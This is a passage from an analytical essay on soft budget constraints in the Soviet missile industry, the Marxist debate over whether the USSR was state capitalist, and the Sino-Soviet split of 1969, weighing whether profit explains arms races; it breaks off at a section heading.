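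The Hungarian economist János Kornai offered a general explanation of why state-owned organizations kept asking for more. A household or firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its spending from its earnings, savings or loans on ordinary terms, and it goes bankrupt if it fails to do so for long enough. Kornai said that an organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects the state to cover its losses through a subsidy, tax concession, easy loan or higher price for its products. The expectation matters most, because a manager who is confident of a rescue will behave differently long before he needs one.

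Kornai connected soft budgets to an almost unlimited appetite for investment. The manager of a socialist factory nearly always wanted a new workshop, because expansion brought prestige and made the next plan easier to fulfil. A capitalist manager may want the same things, but fear of losing money sets some limit on how much he builds. When the state bears the loss, that limit mostly disappears, and only a superior's refusal can stop the project. The socialist manager therefore has a reason to understate the cost at first and ask for the rest once construction is under way.

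In the 1990s the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that a superior may keep paying even if he is sensible and nobody bribes or pressures him. Suppose a project costs 1 to start. Halfway through, it turns out to need 1 more, and it will return 1.5 once finished. The project loses 0.5 overall, so nobody who knew this in advance would approve it.

But the funder finds out only after spending the first 1. If he stops, he loses all of it. If he pays 1 more, he receives 1.5 and his total loss falls to 0.5, so he rescues the project. With these costs, he will finish a project at an overall loss whenever the finished project is worth more than 1 but less than 2.

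The rescue makes sense by itself, but it does harm because managers can predict it. Suppose half of all proposals are good, costing 1 and returning 1.5 without a second payment, and the funder can't tell them apart from the bad ones. Each good project gains 0.5 and each bad one loses 0.5, so on average he gains nothing. If he could credibly promise never to make a second payment, managers who disliked seeing their projects cancelled would stop proposing bad ones, and he would gain 0.5 on every project he funded. But managers don't believe the promise, because they know he will be better off breaking it.

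Dewatripont and Maskin thought that markets could make a lender's refusal to keep funding a project more believable. If the first lender has run out of money, the manager has to find another, who knows less about the project and may expect it to return less than the one unit of capital it needs. If so, the project ends, although a single well-informed lender with enough money would have continued it. The Soviet state was such a lender, since there was no outside source of money to which it could send a designer.

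An arms race makes it even harder to refuse more money. The value of a finished missile depends on what leaders fear, and a designer can influence that. Suppose a half-built missile has already cost 1 and needs another 1 to finish. If leaders think the finished missile will be worth only 0.8, they should cancel it. But if the designer persuades them that the Americans are ahead and the missile is worth 1.5, they will finish it, even though the project loses 0.5 overall. The designer doesn't have to lie, because a real threat also raises the missile's value to them.

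Soft budgets also occur in capitalist economies. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) describes how economists apply the idea to market economies as well as socialist ones. In 1971 the US government guaranteed loans of up to $250 million to keep Lockheed, a large weapons manufacturer, out of bankruptcy. American arms firms with one indispensable customer may have had more in common with Soviet bureaus than with firms selling consumer goods. Comparing the two arms industries therefore does not cleanly separate the effects of hard and soft budgets.

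Soviet leaders also cancelled projects. According to NASA's history of the moon programme, Chelomei lost his spacecraft for the flight around the moon after more than a year of work and spending, despite a direct appeal to the president of the Academy of Sciences. The N1 rocket was also cancelled, but only after four failed launches. The theory of soft budgets allows for such cancellations, because it predicts only that a funder will finish projects that are still worth more than their remaining cost.

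### Two missiles for one job

The best-known quarrel in the Soviet missile industry ended with the state buying both competing weapons. In a similar contest earlier, in the early 1960s, Khrushchev let Chelomei develop the UR-200 missile and Yangel develop the R-36, which had comparable capabilities. RussianSpaceWeb notes that only one was supposed to enter service, and only the R-36 did.

By the late 1960s the Soviet forces were deploying large numbers of Chelomei's light missile, the UR-100, and needed a successor. Chelomei's and Yangel's bureaus made rival proposals. Missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile* reports that Soviet memoirs call their quarrel the "dispute of the century". In August 1969 a Defence Council meeting chaired by Brezhnev approved the Yangel bureau's proposals for modernizing the existing missiles but did not reject Chelomei's. A year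 later the government ordered development of Chelomei's UR-100N, while Yangel's bureau developed the competing MR-UR-100. The leadership was to choose between them after comparing test flights.

Much of the argument was about silos. In Yangel's design, gas pushed the missile out of its silo like a shell from a mortar, and the main engine started only afterwards, so the army could adapt the silos it already had. Chelomei's missile fired its engine inside the silo, and the exhaust needed so much room that builders had to tear out most of the old structure and dig a wider shaft. But his missile was larger and carried six warheads instead of four. Chelomei also hoped it would replace Yangel's heavy missile, the R-36M, because it would be cheaper and easier to mass-produce, but the leadership insisted on keeping a heavy missile.

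Both missiles entered service after the tests. Yangel died in 1971, but his bureau finished its missile. The forces eventually deployed 360 of Chelomei's missiles and 150 of Yangel's, although, according to Missilery.info, Chelomei's had turned out to be more complicated and expensive.

Chelomei's bureau had shortened its test programme to 27 launches after submitting calculations to show that this was enough, but 27 launches proved too few. When crews later fired the missile to its maximum range, the warheads landed much further from their targets than they should have. The missile shook so badly in the last seconds of the first stage's flight that its instruments shut down the engines at the wrong moment. Dozens of these missiles were already on duty. Chelomei wanted to change the control equipment on every missile, but a researcher named Natanzon suggested fitting simple vibration dampers,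 which worked. Technicians had to install them about 20 metres down in the silos. The bureau made 68 test launches of the next version before it entered service.

The leaders may have bought both missiles because they were afraid of leaving all the large liquid-fuelled missiles to one bureau, though this is a guess from Missilery.info. If so, they acted like any careful buyer who wants a second supplier. Lobbying is another possible explanation. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, shared a Lenin Prize for the strengthened silo built for Chelomei's missile, so at least one senior buyer gained honour from the purchase. A third possible explanation follows from Dewatripont and Maskin's argument. By the end of the tests, the government had already paid to develop both missiles, and each may still have been worth more than it would cost to produce.

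We can't tell these explanations apart without the minutes of the decision. The wish to keep a second supplier is a better reason to fund two designs than to deploy both, but a bureau with no production orders would soon have lost its factories and staff. The effect on the arms race is also easy to exaggerate, because both missiles replaced older ones and the 1972 agreement with the United States had frozen the number of silos. Approving both mainly gave the Soviet Union another type of missile, at considerable expense, rather than more missiles.

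Soviet leaders also had a reason to want new missiles that was unrelated to the bureaus. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that virtually all of the officials interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. They had seen from satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together and had little protection overhead, and they inferred that missiles so vulnerable to attack were meant to be fired first. The officials were speaking in retrospect and had some interest in presenting their own build-up as defensive, but their inference from the silos is specific and makes sense.

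### Where new weapons came from

In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the United States and the Soviet Union reached major decisions on nuclear weapons, using sources including designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence and Khrushchev's taped recollections. In the United States, the push for a new weapon usually came "from the bottom", from military officers and researchers in companies and government laboratories. In the Soviet Union it came "from the top", when leaders responded to something a foreign country was doing. The Americans were therefore usually first with a new technology. If the industry's interests drove the Soviet build-up, we would expect new weapons to begin as proposals from designers and ministries, but Evangelista found that this pattern fits the United States better.

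Stalin's order for a hydrogen bomb, which followed Truman's announcement, fits this well. The moon programme fits less neatly, because Korolev had been promoting his giant rocket for years before the leadership approved a landing, though it did so only after the Americans had committed to one. It seems that Soviet designers usually had proposals ready, and that foreign programmes affected which ones the leaders funded and when.

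Evangelista's claim has exceptions. In 1956 the Soviet Union became the first country to launch a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead, according to Siddiqi, and it later launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Biopreparat expanded after the Americans had given up biological weapons. These few cases do not refute the claim, which is about what usually happened. A more serious problem is that Evangelista wrote before the Soviet archives opened, when many of the ministries' internal arguments were still secret, so lobbying from below would have been harder for him to see in Moscow than in Washington. Soviet officials also liked to blame the Americans for every new round of the arms race, and their accounts may exaggerate how reactive they were.

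If Evangelista is broadly right, his finding gives some support to the profit explanation on the American side. Companies that hoped to sell weapons were among those proposing new ones, and this may have made the race faster. But officers and government scientists also proposed weapons, and they stood to advance their careers rather than earn profits. To judge how much the profit motive mattered, we would need to know how many of the important proposals came from companies. A government can also keep the race going without such companies of its own, by waiting for its rival to invent something and then copying it.

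### How far the analogy with profit goes

Soviet bureaus resembled firms most in wanting to grow and lobbying to do so. A designer who needed contracts stood to gain from building a weapon, whatever the Americans did, like the decision-maker with a private gain in the earlier example of two states. But he did not make the final decision, so his gain mattered only as far as he could influence those who did. He had considerable influence because he had friends in the party and secrecy kept other officials from checking his claims.

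The analogy is weaker for leftover money. A shareholder owns whatever remains after a company has paid its costs, so waste leaves him with less. Nobody in the Soviet system had that claim. If Chelomei had built his missile for a hundred million roubles less, he could not have kept the difference, and his bureau might have received a smaller budget the next year. Profit gives people a reason to sell more weapons, but also a reason to cancel one that is going to lose money. Soviet managers had a similar reason to seek more weapons orders but very little reason to cancel a wasteful project.

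Soviet design bureaus also could not go bankrupt. Between 1965 and 1968 Chelomei's bureau lost the UR-200, its spacecraft and its moon rocket. It survived and went on to supply hundreds of missiles, whereas a private company that had staked its own money on all three projects might well have closed. An arms industry without profit could therefore be harder to restrain in some respects than a private one, although a private firm that the government always rescues would be just as hard to restrain.

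Arms exports are the clearest case of profit in the ordinary sense. One of Akhromeev's objections to publishing the military budget was that Soviet exporters sold weapons at world prices and made a good profit, and that buyers would demand discounts if they learned how little the weapons cost to make. The money went to the state rather than to private owners, but the state clearly wanted it. Export profit could help explain why the Soviet Union made so many tanks and fighters, but not why it made intercontinental missiles, which it did not sell.

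The industry's wish to grow also does not easily explain the timing of the arms race. Ministries and designers wanted bigger programmes in almost every year of the Cold War, so that alone cannot explain the decision in 1950 to build a hydrogen bomb or the decision in 1964 to go to the moon. American programmes explain those dates much better. When Reagan announced his missile shield in 1983, industry leaders again had proposals for answering it, and they needed the American plan to justify those proposals.

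## The reply that Soviet arming was capitalism in another form

The best-known argument that the Soviet Union was capitalist, and so not a counterexample to the profit explanation, comes from Tony Cliff, a Marxist from Palestine who moved to Britain in 1946. Choonara recounts in *The monetary and the military* that Cliff made the argument in 1948 for a small Trotskyist party. Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, had believed that the Soviet Union was still a workers' state, though a degenerate one. Cliff argued that Stalin's officials had become a new ruling class by the late 1920s. He called their system state capitalism, meaning that the state owned production and competed with other states as capitalist firms compete with each other.

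### Cliff's argument

In *State Capitalism in Russia*, Cliff began with the law of value, Marx's account of how competition between independent producers allocates labour through exchange. If people in a market economy want more shoes than shoemakers produce, the price rises, shoemaking becomes more profitable, and capital and workers move into it until supply catches up, without anyone deciding how much of society's labour should go into shoes. Inside a factory, however, the owner decides who makes what, and the workshops don't sell parts to each other. Marx used "commodity" for something independent producers make for sale, so a half-finished shoe passing between two workshops in the same factory is not a commodity.

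Cliff's next premise was that the Soviet economy, viewed by itself, resembled one big factory. A shortage of shoes might push up their price, but factories would make more only if planners ordered them to. The state owned both the steelworks and the tractor plant, so a sale between them was mostly bookkeeping. Planners did use prices to compare costs, but Cliff thought this was because the Soviet economy was more complex than that of a pharaoh, who could divide his slaves between farms and pyramids without prices. He concluded that the law of value did not drive the Soviet economy from inside. Most Soviet economists had agreed that the law had no place under socialism, until a party journal reversed the official position in 1943.

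Cliff then asked why the planners chose steel over shoes. He thought their choice would have been "absolutely arbitrary" without foreign rivals. But competition with other states meant they had to hold down wages and install better machinery or fall behind, like a factory owner whose competitors are cutting costs. A capitalist firm also plans its own production while competing with other firms, so he saw no basic difference between its position and that of the Soviet state.

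The last step deals with weapons. Soviet foreign trade fell by about two-thirds between 1930 and 1937 in current prices, and the state's control of imports protected its factories from foreign goods. Competition was therefore mainly military. A private manufacturer doesn't care whether he makes guns or butter if both bring in the same profit. In Marxist terms, he wants exchange value (what a product will fetch) and cares about use value (what it is good for) only because nobody buys useless things. A state preparing for war cares a great deal about use value, because it needs tanks that can stop an invasion. Cliff admitted that this looks like the opposite of capitalism. But he argued that the tanks were only a means of winning a competition, and that the competition forced Soviet rulers to accumulate, which means putting the surplus that workers produce into more factories and machines.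 He and his followers thought that this compulsion made the system capitalist.

Stalin's words support part of the argument. He said the country was fifty years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up, or they would crush it. Howl (1990), in *The law of value and the USSR*, adds that the party congress of December 1927 told planners to favour industries that mattered for defence. Goods for use in further production rose from 33% of industrial output in 1928 to 61% in 1940. Fear of foreign powers seems a good explanation for the emphasis on heavy industry in those years.

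Without foreign rivals, the planners would still have wanted to keep their privileges and avoid strikes and peasant revolts, so their choices need not have been arbitrary. *The Inconsistencies of Ernest Mandel* (Harman 1969), a defence of Cliff's theory, explains Soviet wages and investment before 1928 by the pressure that different social groups put on the state. Cliff's argument requires that only foreign competition could have driven Soviet growth, and he reaches that conclusion partly by leaving out such domestic pressures.

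### Mandel's objections and Harman's answers

Ernest Mandel, a Belgian economist and a leader of the Fourth International, which Trotsky had founded, regarded the Soviet Union as a society stuck between capitalism and socialism. In *A theory which has not withstood the test of facts* (1990), he objected that capitalism means generalized production for sale. A capitalist with a warehouse full of televisions has not accumulated capital until he sells them, because he can't pay wages or buy machines with televisions. But in the Soviet Union, officials decided the main investments directly. For seventy years they had moved resources from profitable enterprises to loss-making ones, which Mandel considered unthinkable in an economy governed by the law of value.

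Cliff had said that the law of value acted on the Soviet Union through the world market, so Mandel looked for its effects in the Soviet economy. Foreign competition closes enterprises that can't match the price of imports, as it had closed Mexican steelworks and British coal mines. But Mandel estimated, without giving a source, that at least two thirds of Soviet enterprises did not compete with those in capitalist countries. He added that no Soviet arms factory had closed because its costs were higher than American, German or Japanese ones. The two sides in the arms race did not exchange their weapons for anything, and he thought capitalist competition required exchange.

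Mandel's other main objection was based on the recent fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe, where the new governments were bringing back capitalism. He asked how anyone could restore capitalism in a country that already had it. He saw no reason to use the same word for state capitalism and private capitalism if they differ in kind. If they differ only in degree, he argued, then North and South Korea have basically the same kind of society.

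Chris Harman, a member of the British party that grew out of Cliff's group, replied in the same issue of *International Socialism*. In *Criticism which does not withstand the test of logic*, Harman (1990) accused Mandel of describing capitalism as it was in Marx's day. Large modern companies plan production internally and often keep unprofitable divisions going. Western governments pay arms manufacturers their costs plus a profit, which keeps inefficient ones in business. If planning and subsidies were enough to make an economy non-capitalist, much of the western economy would not be capitalist either. Harman argued that competition still limits companies and states from outside, because a company that makes an overall loss eventually closes and a state that can't match its rivals' firepower eventually risks defeat.

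This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every part of a capitalist economy must make a profit, but a weaker one to Mandel's point about exchange. A company learns whether its costs are too high whenever it tries to sell something. The Soviet government could have found out for certain whether its own were too high only by fighting the United States, and its nuclear weapons made a war unlikely whether or not its tank factories were efficient. This difference helps explain how Soviet design bureaus could waste so much for so long.

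Mandel asked in 1970 what economic mechanism was supposed to let arms competition determine Soviet development. Howl answered that it worked through the political decisions of officials, who constantly compared Soviet and American productivity. Abel Aganbegyan, an economist associated with Gorbachev's reforms, estimated that Soviet productivity was two and a half to three times lower than American productivity. Officials clearly did make such comparisons. But a government that orders more steel because it sees that it is falling behind a rival is making a political judgment about a threat, and it could make the same judgment if neither country were capitalist.

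Harman had a better argument against Mandel's own account of Soviet growth. Mandel had written that Soviet officials managed the economy to satisfy their own wish to consume, though he denied in 1990 that this explained the whole economy. Harman pointed out that this wish could hardly explain why the country needed hundreds of millions of tons of iron and steel while the output of consumer goods nearly stagnated. Mandel had also appealed to the "inner logic" of a planned economy, but planners can aim for any level of output. Competition with other states explains the demand for steel much better, whether or not we call that competition capitalist.

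On the restoration of capitalism, Harman replied that Eastern Europe was moving neither forwards nor backwards but "sidewards", from one way of organizing exploitation to another. State appointees still ran at least 80% of industry in Hungary and Poland, and most of the privatized firms had gone to people from the old party elite. This shows who kept power, but not whether the economy still worked the same way. The same manager may behave very differently once his firm can go bankrupt. Harman noted that Warsaw's shops were nearly empty in 1989 but by 1990 were full of goods that working people couldn't afford. Mandel had called shortages typical of the Soviet system and unsold goods typical of capitalism, so this change supports his case more than Harman's.

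Cliff's followers also disagreed with him about Soviet workers. Marx thought capitalism requires people who sell their ability to work, and Cliff argued that this sale was a formality when the state was the only employer. Howl objected that Soviet workers really did sell their ability to work. He argued that they changed jobs more often than workers in the advanced western countries, and that managers hoarded labour and paid bonuses to attract people to unpopular places. If he is right, the Soviet Union was more like a capitalist country than Cliff believed, but for reasons that have little to do with the arms race.

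### Ticktin's alternative

Another Marxist position was that the Soviet Union was neither capitalist nor socialist. In *Towards a political economy of the USSR*, Ticktin (1973) drew on almost five years of living there to argue that profit was only an accounting device in an economy without competition. Money mattered less than in the West, because factories and local councils allocated housing, and getting food often depended on the right contacts and time to queue. But he did not consider the economy planned either, because enterprises misled the central planners about what they could produce and followed only the most detailed instructions. This caused enormous waste, and more people repaired machinery than made it.

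Ticktin agreed with Cliff that accumulation was a major feature of the Soviet economy, but he didn't think defence explained it. According to one of the best estimates he knew, about three-quarters of engineering output went to non-military uses. When military spending fell after the Second World War and again after the Korean War, investment in non-military heavy industry grew faster than consumption. If the arms race had been the main reason for low consumption, we would expect consumption to have grown faster in those periods.

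Other evidence fits Cliff's theory better. In the late 1960s, Soviet officials invested less in farming than they had planned and blamed the international situation. Harman adds that farming lost out to industry and weapons again when relations with the United States worsened around 1980. He could also answer Ticktin by saying that heavy industry was preparation for later rounds of the arms race, since missiles require steel. That is reasonable up to a point, but if every kind of investment counts as preparation for war, no pattern of spending could be evidence against Cliff.

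### Capitalism as a world system

World-systems theorists reach a similar conclusion without claiming that the Soviet state was a firm. They apply the term "capitalist" to the world economy as a whole rather than to each country in it. Wallerstein, in *Marx, Marxism-Leninism, and Socialist Experiences in the Modern World-System*, places Russia in the "semiperiphery", between the rich industrial countries and the poor agricultural ones. He calls Stalin's policy of building socialism in one country "mercantilist", meaning that the state protected and promoted national industry to compete with other states. Soviet leaders boasted about their success in the "socialist accumulation of capital" until the 1980s, and Wallerstein sees their haste to industrialize as continuing a policy that began under the tsars.

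The American sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn put more weight on military competition. In *The Soviet Union, China and the World-System* (1995), he wrote that the revolution of 1917 was an attempt to create a separate system, but that it failed because the new state had to build up its military strength and negotiate with the great powers to survive. Soviet leaders partly protected their economy from world markets, but so had other countries trying to catch up, including the United States, which used tariffs to protect its young industries in the nineteenth century. Brucan, in *The Hard-Earned Integration of the East in the World Economic System* (2000), similarly describes world socialism as a subsystem of the capitalist world-system. He thinks Russia had no chance of building an economy opposed to capitalism while capitalism dominated the rest of the world.

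Chase-Dunn argues that a state that has to arm and negotiate has not escaped capitalism. Such a state has clearly not escaped competition between states, but the conclusion follows only if that competition is part of capitalism, as Wallerstein held. States might still compete without capitalism, even if capitalism benefited from their rivalry.

Two other Marxists, Albert Szymanski and Vicente Navarro, argued in the same debate that the socialist states were largely a separate system. Mandel's estimate that Soviet trade with the advanced capitalist countries was about 1% of output supports them, though Harman replied that a little trade can matter a great deal if it brings in goods a country can't make itself. Chase-Dunn observed that Russia and China later became more closely reintegrated into the capitalist world economy, which also suggests that they had been partly outside it. If Szymanski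 and Navarro were right, the Soviet-American arms race was between two systems, only one of which was capitalist.

Wallerstein's own account of the early Cold War fits the coordination explanation well. He writes that the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe partly because it feared an American attack and a revival of German power. He thinks Soviet leaders completely misread American strategy, and that the United States was content to leave Stalin with a small empire. If he is right, mistaken fear was enough to make Soviet leaders seek more military protection. The security dilemma predicts such behaviour without reference to markets.

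### Testing the replies for circularity

Both replies risk making the profit explanation true by definition. If any arms race counts as proof that the rivals are capitalist, there can be no example of one between non-capitalist states. How serious this problem is depends on the criteria for calling a race capitalist.

| A race counts as capitalist if... | What would show that some races are not capitalist |
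|---|---|
| every state in it has firms competing for profit | A race involving a state without such firms, such as the Soviet Union |
| at least one state in it has such firms | A race between two states without them |
| it forces each side to keep changing how it produces things (Harman) | A race in which methods of production stay much the same |
| it takes place inside the capitalist world economy (Wallerstein) | A race before that economy existed, or outside it |
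| the rivals compete militarily | Nothing |

Cliff's followers rejected the last of these definitions. Mandel had raised the case of Rome and Carthage, which fought each other without being capitalist. Harman answered that neither city had to keep reorganizing its workshops and farms to match changes in the other's, whereas Soviet and western producers did. By his test, then, some rivalries were not capitalist, at least in the ancient world.

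But almost every modern case is bound to meet the test. Two industrial states in a long arms race have to keep improving their weapons and the factories that make them, whoever owns those factories. Harman accordingly treated the Soviet Union and China as two state capitalist competitors. His test seems to identify dependence on industrial technology rather than capitalism.

Harman also accepted that foreign capitalism had threatened Russia from 1917 to 1928 without making it capitalist. In those years Russia faced a civil war and foreign intervention, more immediate dangers than anything it faced in 1928. He explained the later change by saying that Soviet leaders first hoped for revolutions abroad, then tried to ignore the power of foreign capitalism, and finally decided to imitate it. A large group of officials around Bukharin opposed that decision. If Harman is right, foreign pressure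 alone did not determine how the Soviet economy worked, and the leaders' aims must be part of the explanation.

Another objection was that even a genuine workers' state would have to arm itself against attack. Howl agreed, but said that its workers would decide how much consumption to give up and would not accumulate for the sake of accumulation. Two democratic workers' states racing against each other could therefore be a counterexample to Cliff's theory, but no such pair has existed. If one ever did, a defender of the theory could claim that the workers had not really been in control, unless there were an agreed way of checking who was.

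Harman compared the law of value to the law of gravity. An object falling through the air does not accelerate at exactly 32 feet per second per second, but we still have to start from the law of gravity to understand its fall. Physicists can measure air resistance and predict how fast the object will fall, but neither Cliff nor Harman gave a rule for predicting how much steel Soviet planners would order under a given amount of foreign pressure. Cliff's theory still implies that military tension would shift Soviet investment towards heavy industry. We can test this against the mixed evidence on farming and consumption, but that evidence does not show whether the pressure was capitalist.

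World-systems accounts that place the socialist states within the capitalist system can be tested only against much older rivalries. If the socialist states formed a separate system, Soviet arming could count as evidence against the profit explanation.

### From profit to rivalry between states

Even if capitalism is defined to include the Soviet Union, Cliff's version doesn't support the claim that firms competing for profit cause dangerous races. He accepted that profit did not determine how the Soviet state invested. In his account, Soviet rulers built up heavy industry and weapons because other states might otherwise defeat them, which is close to the coordination explanation. Describing the same decisions without the word "capitalism" would hardly change the predictions about weapons.

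Cliff's theory also does not imply that nationalization in one country would end a race. Cliff and his followers wanted workers to take power internationally, a much larger change than transferring factories to the state.

A Marxist would still object that the coordination explanation starts with rivals that cannot hold each other to agreements, without explaining why those rivals exist or what they are fighting over. Bukharin, whom Harman quotes, argued in 1915 that competition was shrinking within countries, as companies merged and worked with their governments, but growing fiercer between countries. On this view, capitalism created the modern form of the rivalry, even if a state without private firms could later join in. To assess that claim, we would need to know how rivalries between states changed as capitalism developed, which the Soviet case alone can't show.

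Marxists would also object to treating a state as a single player with one set of preferences. Soviet officials chose the weapons, while workers and peasants bore most of the burden. In the contest model, a ruler who can shift the burden of effort onto other people will race harder. Howl's claim that workers would choose differently is therefore plausible, although voters who fear an invasion may also support a large army.

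Capitalism could also have prolonged the race on the western side. Michael Kidron, one of Cliff's collaborators, argued that military spending helped to prevent slumps after the Second World War by absorbing money that companies would otherwise have put into too many new factories. According to Choonara, Kidron estimated that about half of Britain's investable surplus had gone to the military since around 1950. If he was right, western governments had an economic reason to keep spending even when they felt less threatened. The coordination explanation leaves this motive out, though it could include the motive as a private gain from building.

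The sharpest practical disagreement is about treaties. If rivals race because they can't hold each other to limits, inspections and enforceable agreements should help even if neither side changes its economic system. The agreements of 1972 are some evidence for this, since they limited missile launchers and missile defences without changing who owned the factories in the United States or the Soviet Union. A Marxist could answer that the competition moved to whatever the agreements didn't cover, and both sides did keep replacing old missiles with better ones.

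## The Soviet Union and China as rivals

The Soviet Union and China are the best modern test of whether a race needs a capitalist country on at least one side. Cliff's followers called both state capitalist, but neither had shareholders or private arms manufacturers in the 1960s, when they went from allies to enemies. In 1969 their soldiers killed each other in clashes on the frozen Ussuri River, and Soviet officials asked foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

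### Soviet help with a Chinese bomb

China wanted a bomb mainly because of the United States. The Chinese leader Mao Zedong expected nuclear weapons to raise the country's standing and protect it from Western bullying, according to a scholar cited in the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, Chinese guns shelled Jinmen, an island just off the mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held, in September 1954, and the United States threatened China with nuclear attack. In January 1955, with the crisis unresolved and Chinese geologists reporting new finds of uranium, Mao and his colleagues approved a weapons programme.

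When Mao asked Khrushchev for help with a bomb in October 1954, the Soviet Union had already promised to protect China with its own weapons. Khrushchev told him that this protection made a Chinese bomb unnecessary, and offered a small research reactor instead. But Mao could not have forced Soviet leaders to keep their promise if it meant risking Moscow, so he had a reason to arm even though the two socialist states were allies.

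Khrushchev became more generous in 1957. That June his rivals in the party leadership tried to remove him, and Mao supported him. In October the Soviet government agreed to supply China with missiles, equipment for enriching uranium and a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. Shen and Xia see the agreement as a reward for Mao's support. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), had attributed earlier Soviet offers of help to a need for Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this explanation because in 1956 the Soviet government itself proposed to withdraw its investment from Chinese uranium mining and let the Chinese run it. If they are right, politics explains the aid better than trade does.

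In November 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist parties that if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. The following summer his forces shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow, which then felt obliged to promise in public to defend China. During the fighting an American-made Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. Khrushchev wanted it, but the Chinese kept it for months and then handed it over without the sensor that guided it.

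Soviet officials had meanwhile loaded the model bomb into sealed railway cars, but the order to send it never came. The Soviet Central Committee explained in its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) that the delivery could endanger the arms talks in Geneva. Shen and Xia think the shelling and the missile mattered more, because they had convinced Khrushchev that Mao was reckless and unreliable. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, and the Chinese had finished only 9 of 30 planned nuclear projects. They named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter, and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia think the Chinese could not have done so by then without the earlier Soviet help.

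### Why the allies fell out

Historians disagree about what mattered most in the split. Lorenz Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008) emphasizes ideology. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956 and wanted peaceful coexistence with the West. Mao thought Stalin had been 70% correct, and by 1964 he was calling the Soviet Union a dictatorship of big capitalists. But Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) points out that Khrushchev's attack on Stalin also hurt Mao's authority, so it is hard to tell how much of Mao's anger was about doctrine.

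Sergey Radchenko's *Two Suns in the Heavens* (2009) gives more attention to the struggle for leadership of the communist movement. Mao thought himself better qualified to lead it than Khrushchev, and Khrushchev thought Mao was envious. When China asked for help building submarines in 1958, the Soviet government proposed a jointly owned fleet. Mao saw this as an attempt to control China and later said the break began that year.

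The Soviet Union and China had a real territorial dispute, but they came close to settling much of it. An 1860 treaty, which China regarded as forced on it, made the Amur and Ussuri rivers part of the border but didn't make clear who owned the islands in them. In 1964 Soviet negotiators agreed to run the border along the main channel, which would have given China about 400 islands. China also wanted them to admit, before signing anything, that the old treaty was unequal. They refused because the admission would have undermined the Soviet claim to the land it held if the new treaty then fell through. As with the Baruch Plan, neither side wanted to take the risky step first.

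The talks ended after Mao told Japanese visitors that China had not yet presented its bill for the land east of Lake Baikal. He later claimed that he had only been firing "blank shots" to get a better treaty. Gerson doubts this, because Mao often presented his mistakes as strategy.

Some scholars think Mao wanted a foreign crisis to distract people from troubles at home. Lin Biao, his defence minister, reportedly said that border clashes would raise the army's prestige. But the political scientist Taylor Fravel, whom Gerson cites, objects that Mao would have gained more from a crisis a few years earlier, when he feared losing control of the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against supposed enemies within the party. This is a good argument against domestic politics as the main cause of the 1969 fighting, though Mao may still have found the quarrel useful once it had started.

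Fear mattered more as the armies grew. In August 1968 Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its reforms, and Brezhnev's government then claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries. Chinese leaders worried that China might be next. The doctrine did not apply to capitalist countries, so in this respect sharing an economic system with the Soviet Union made China less safe.

Ideology and the struggle for leadership probably best explain why the alliance ended, and fear best explains why the quarrel became military. Capitalism was still indirectly involved, since the two parties were arguing partly about how to deal with the United States. But none of these causes involved competition for profit.

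### The war scare of 1969

On the night of 1 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, a small, uninhabited and often flooded island in the Ussuri River. The next morning a Chinese patrol walked onto the island in plain view. When Soviet border guards came out to order it off, the Chinese opened fire, and 31 Soviet soldiers died in the fighting. Nobody outside China knows how many men the Chinese lost.

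Gerson thinks Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders instead concluded that if China would attack when it was so much weaker, they could not tell what it might do next. On 15 March the two sides fought over the island again, and the Soviet forces used tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds. Most scholars think the Soviet side started this second battle, though the evidence is thin. Mao then told his army to stop fighting. The episode resembles a security dilemma because each side thought it was defending itself, but China's ambush was much more provocative than the precautions that usually start a security dilemma.

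Soviet radio broadcasts in Chinese began to hint at nuclear war, but Chinese leaders mostly ignored them. During the summer, Soviet officials took the more alarming step of asking several foreign communist parties, and the Americans, how they would react to an attack on China. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) includes the American record of a conversation on 18 August in which Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The official replied that his government would be very concerned and would want to keep out of it.

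The State Department put the chance of such an attack at well under 50% and thought Davydov was just curious. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed because he thought Soviet officials would not ask such a question lightly. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was testing a real plan, trying to frighten China, or both. American officials had also sounded out Moscow in the early 1960s about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, so the idea of destroying a rival's programme early appealed to both capitalist and communist governments.

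Chinese leaders took the threat seriously after the head of the CIA told reporters about the soundings on 27 August. They agreed to talks, then came to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. In October they left Beijing and put their few nuclear weapons on full alert, the only time China is known to have done so. The talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two countries did not reach a conclusive settlement for more than a decade.

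The scare helped to bring China and the United States together. Nixon was already trying to send friendly messages to Beijing through Pakistan and Romania. Allen Whiting, an American specialist on China, had told Kissinger that China needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union. Kissinger visited Beijing secretly in 1971, and Nixon went in 1972. China had turned to the leading capitalist power for help against another socialist state. The view that states seek help against whichever strong neighbour frightens them most explains this much more easily than the view that capitalism is the main source of danger between states.

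### An arms race or a one-sided build-up

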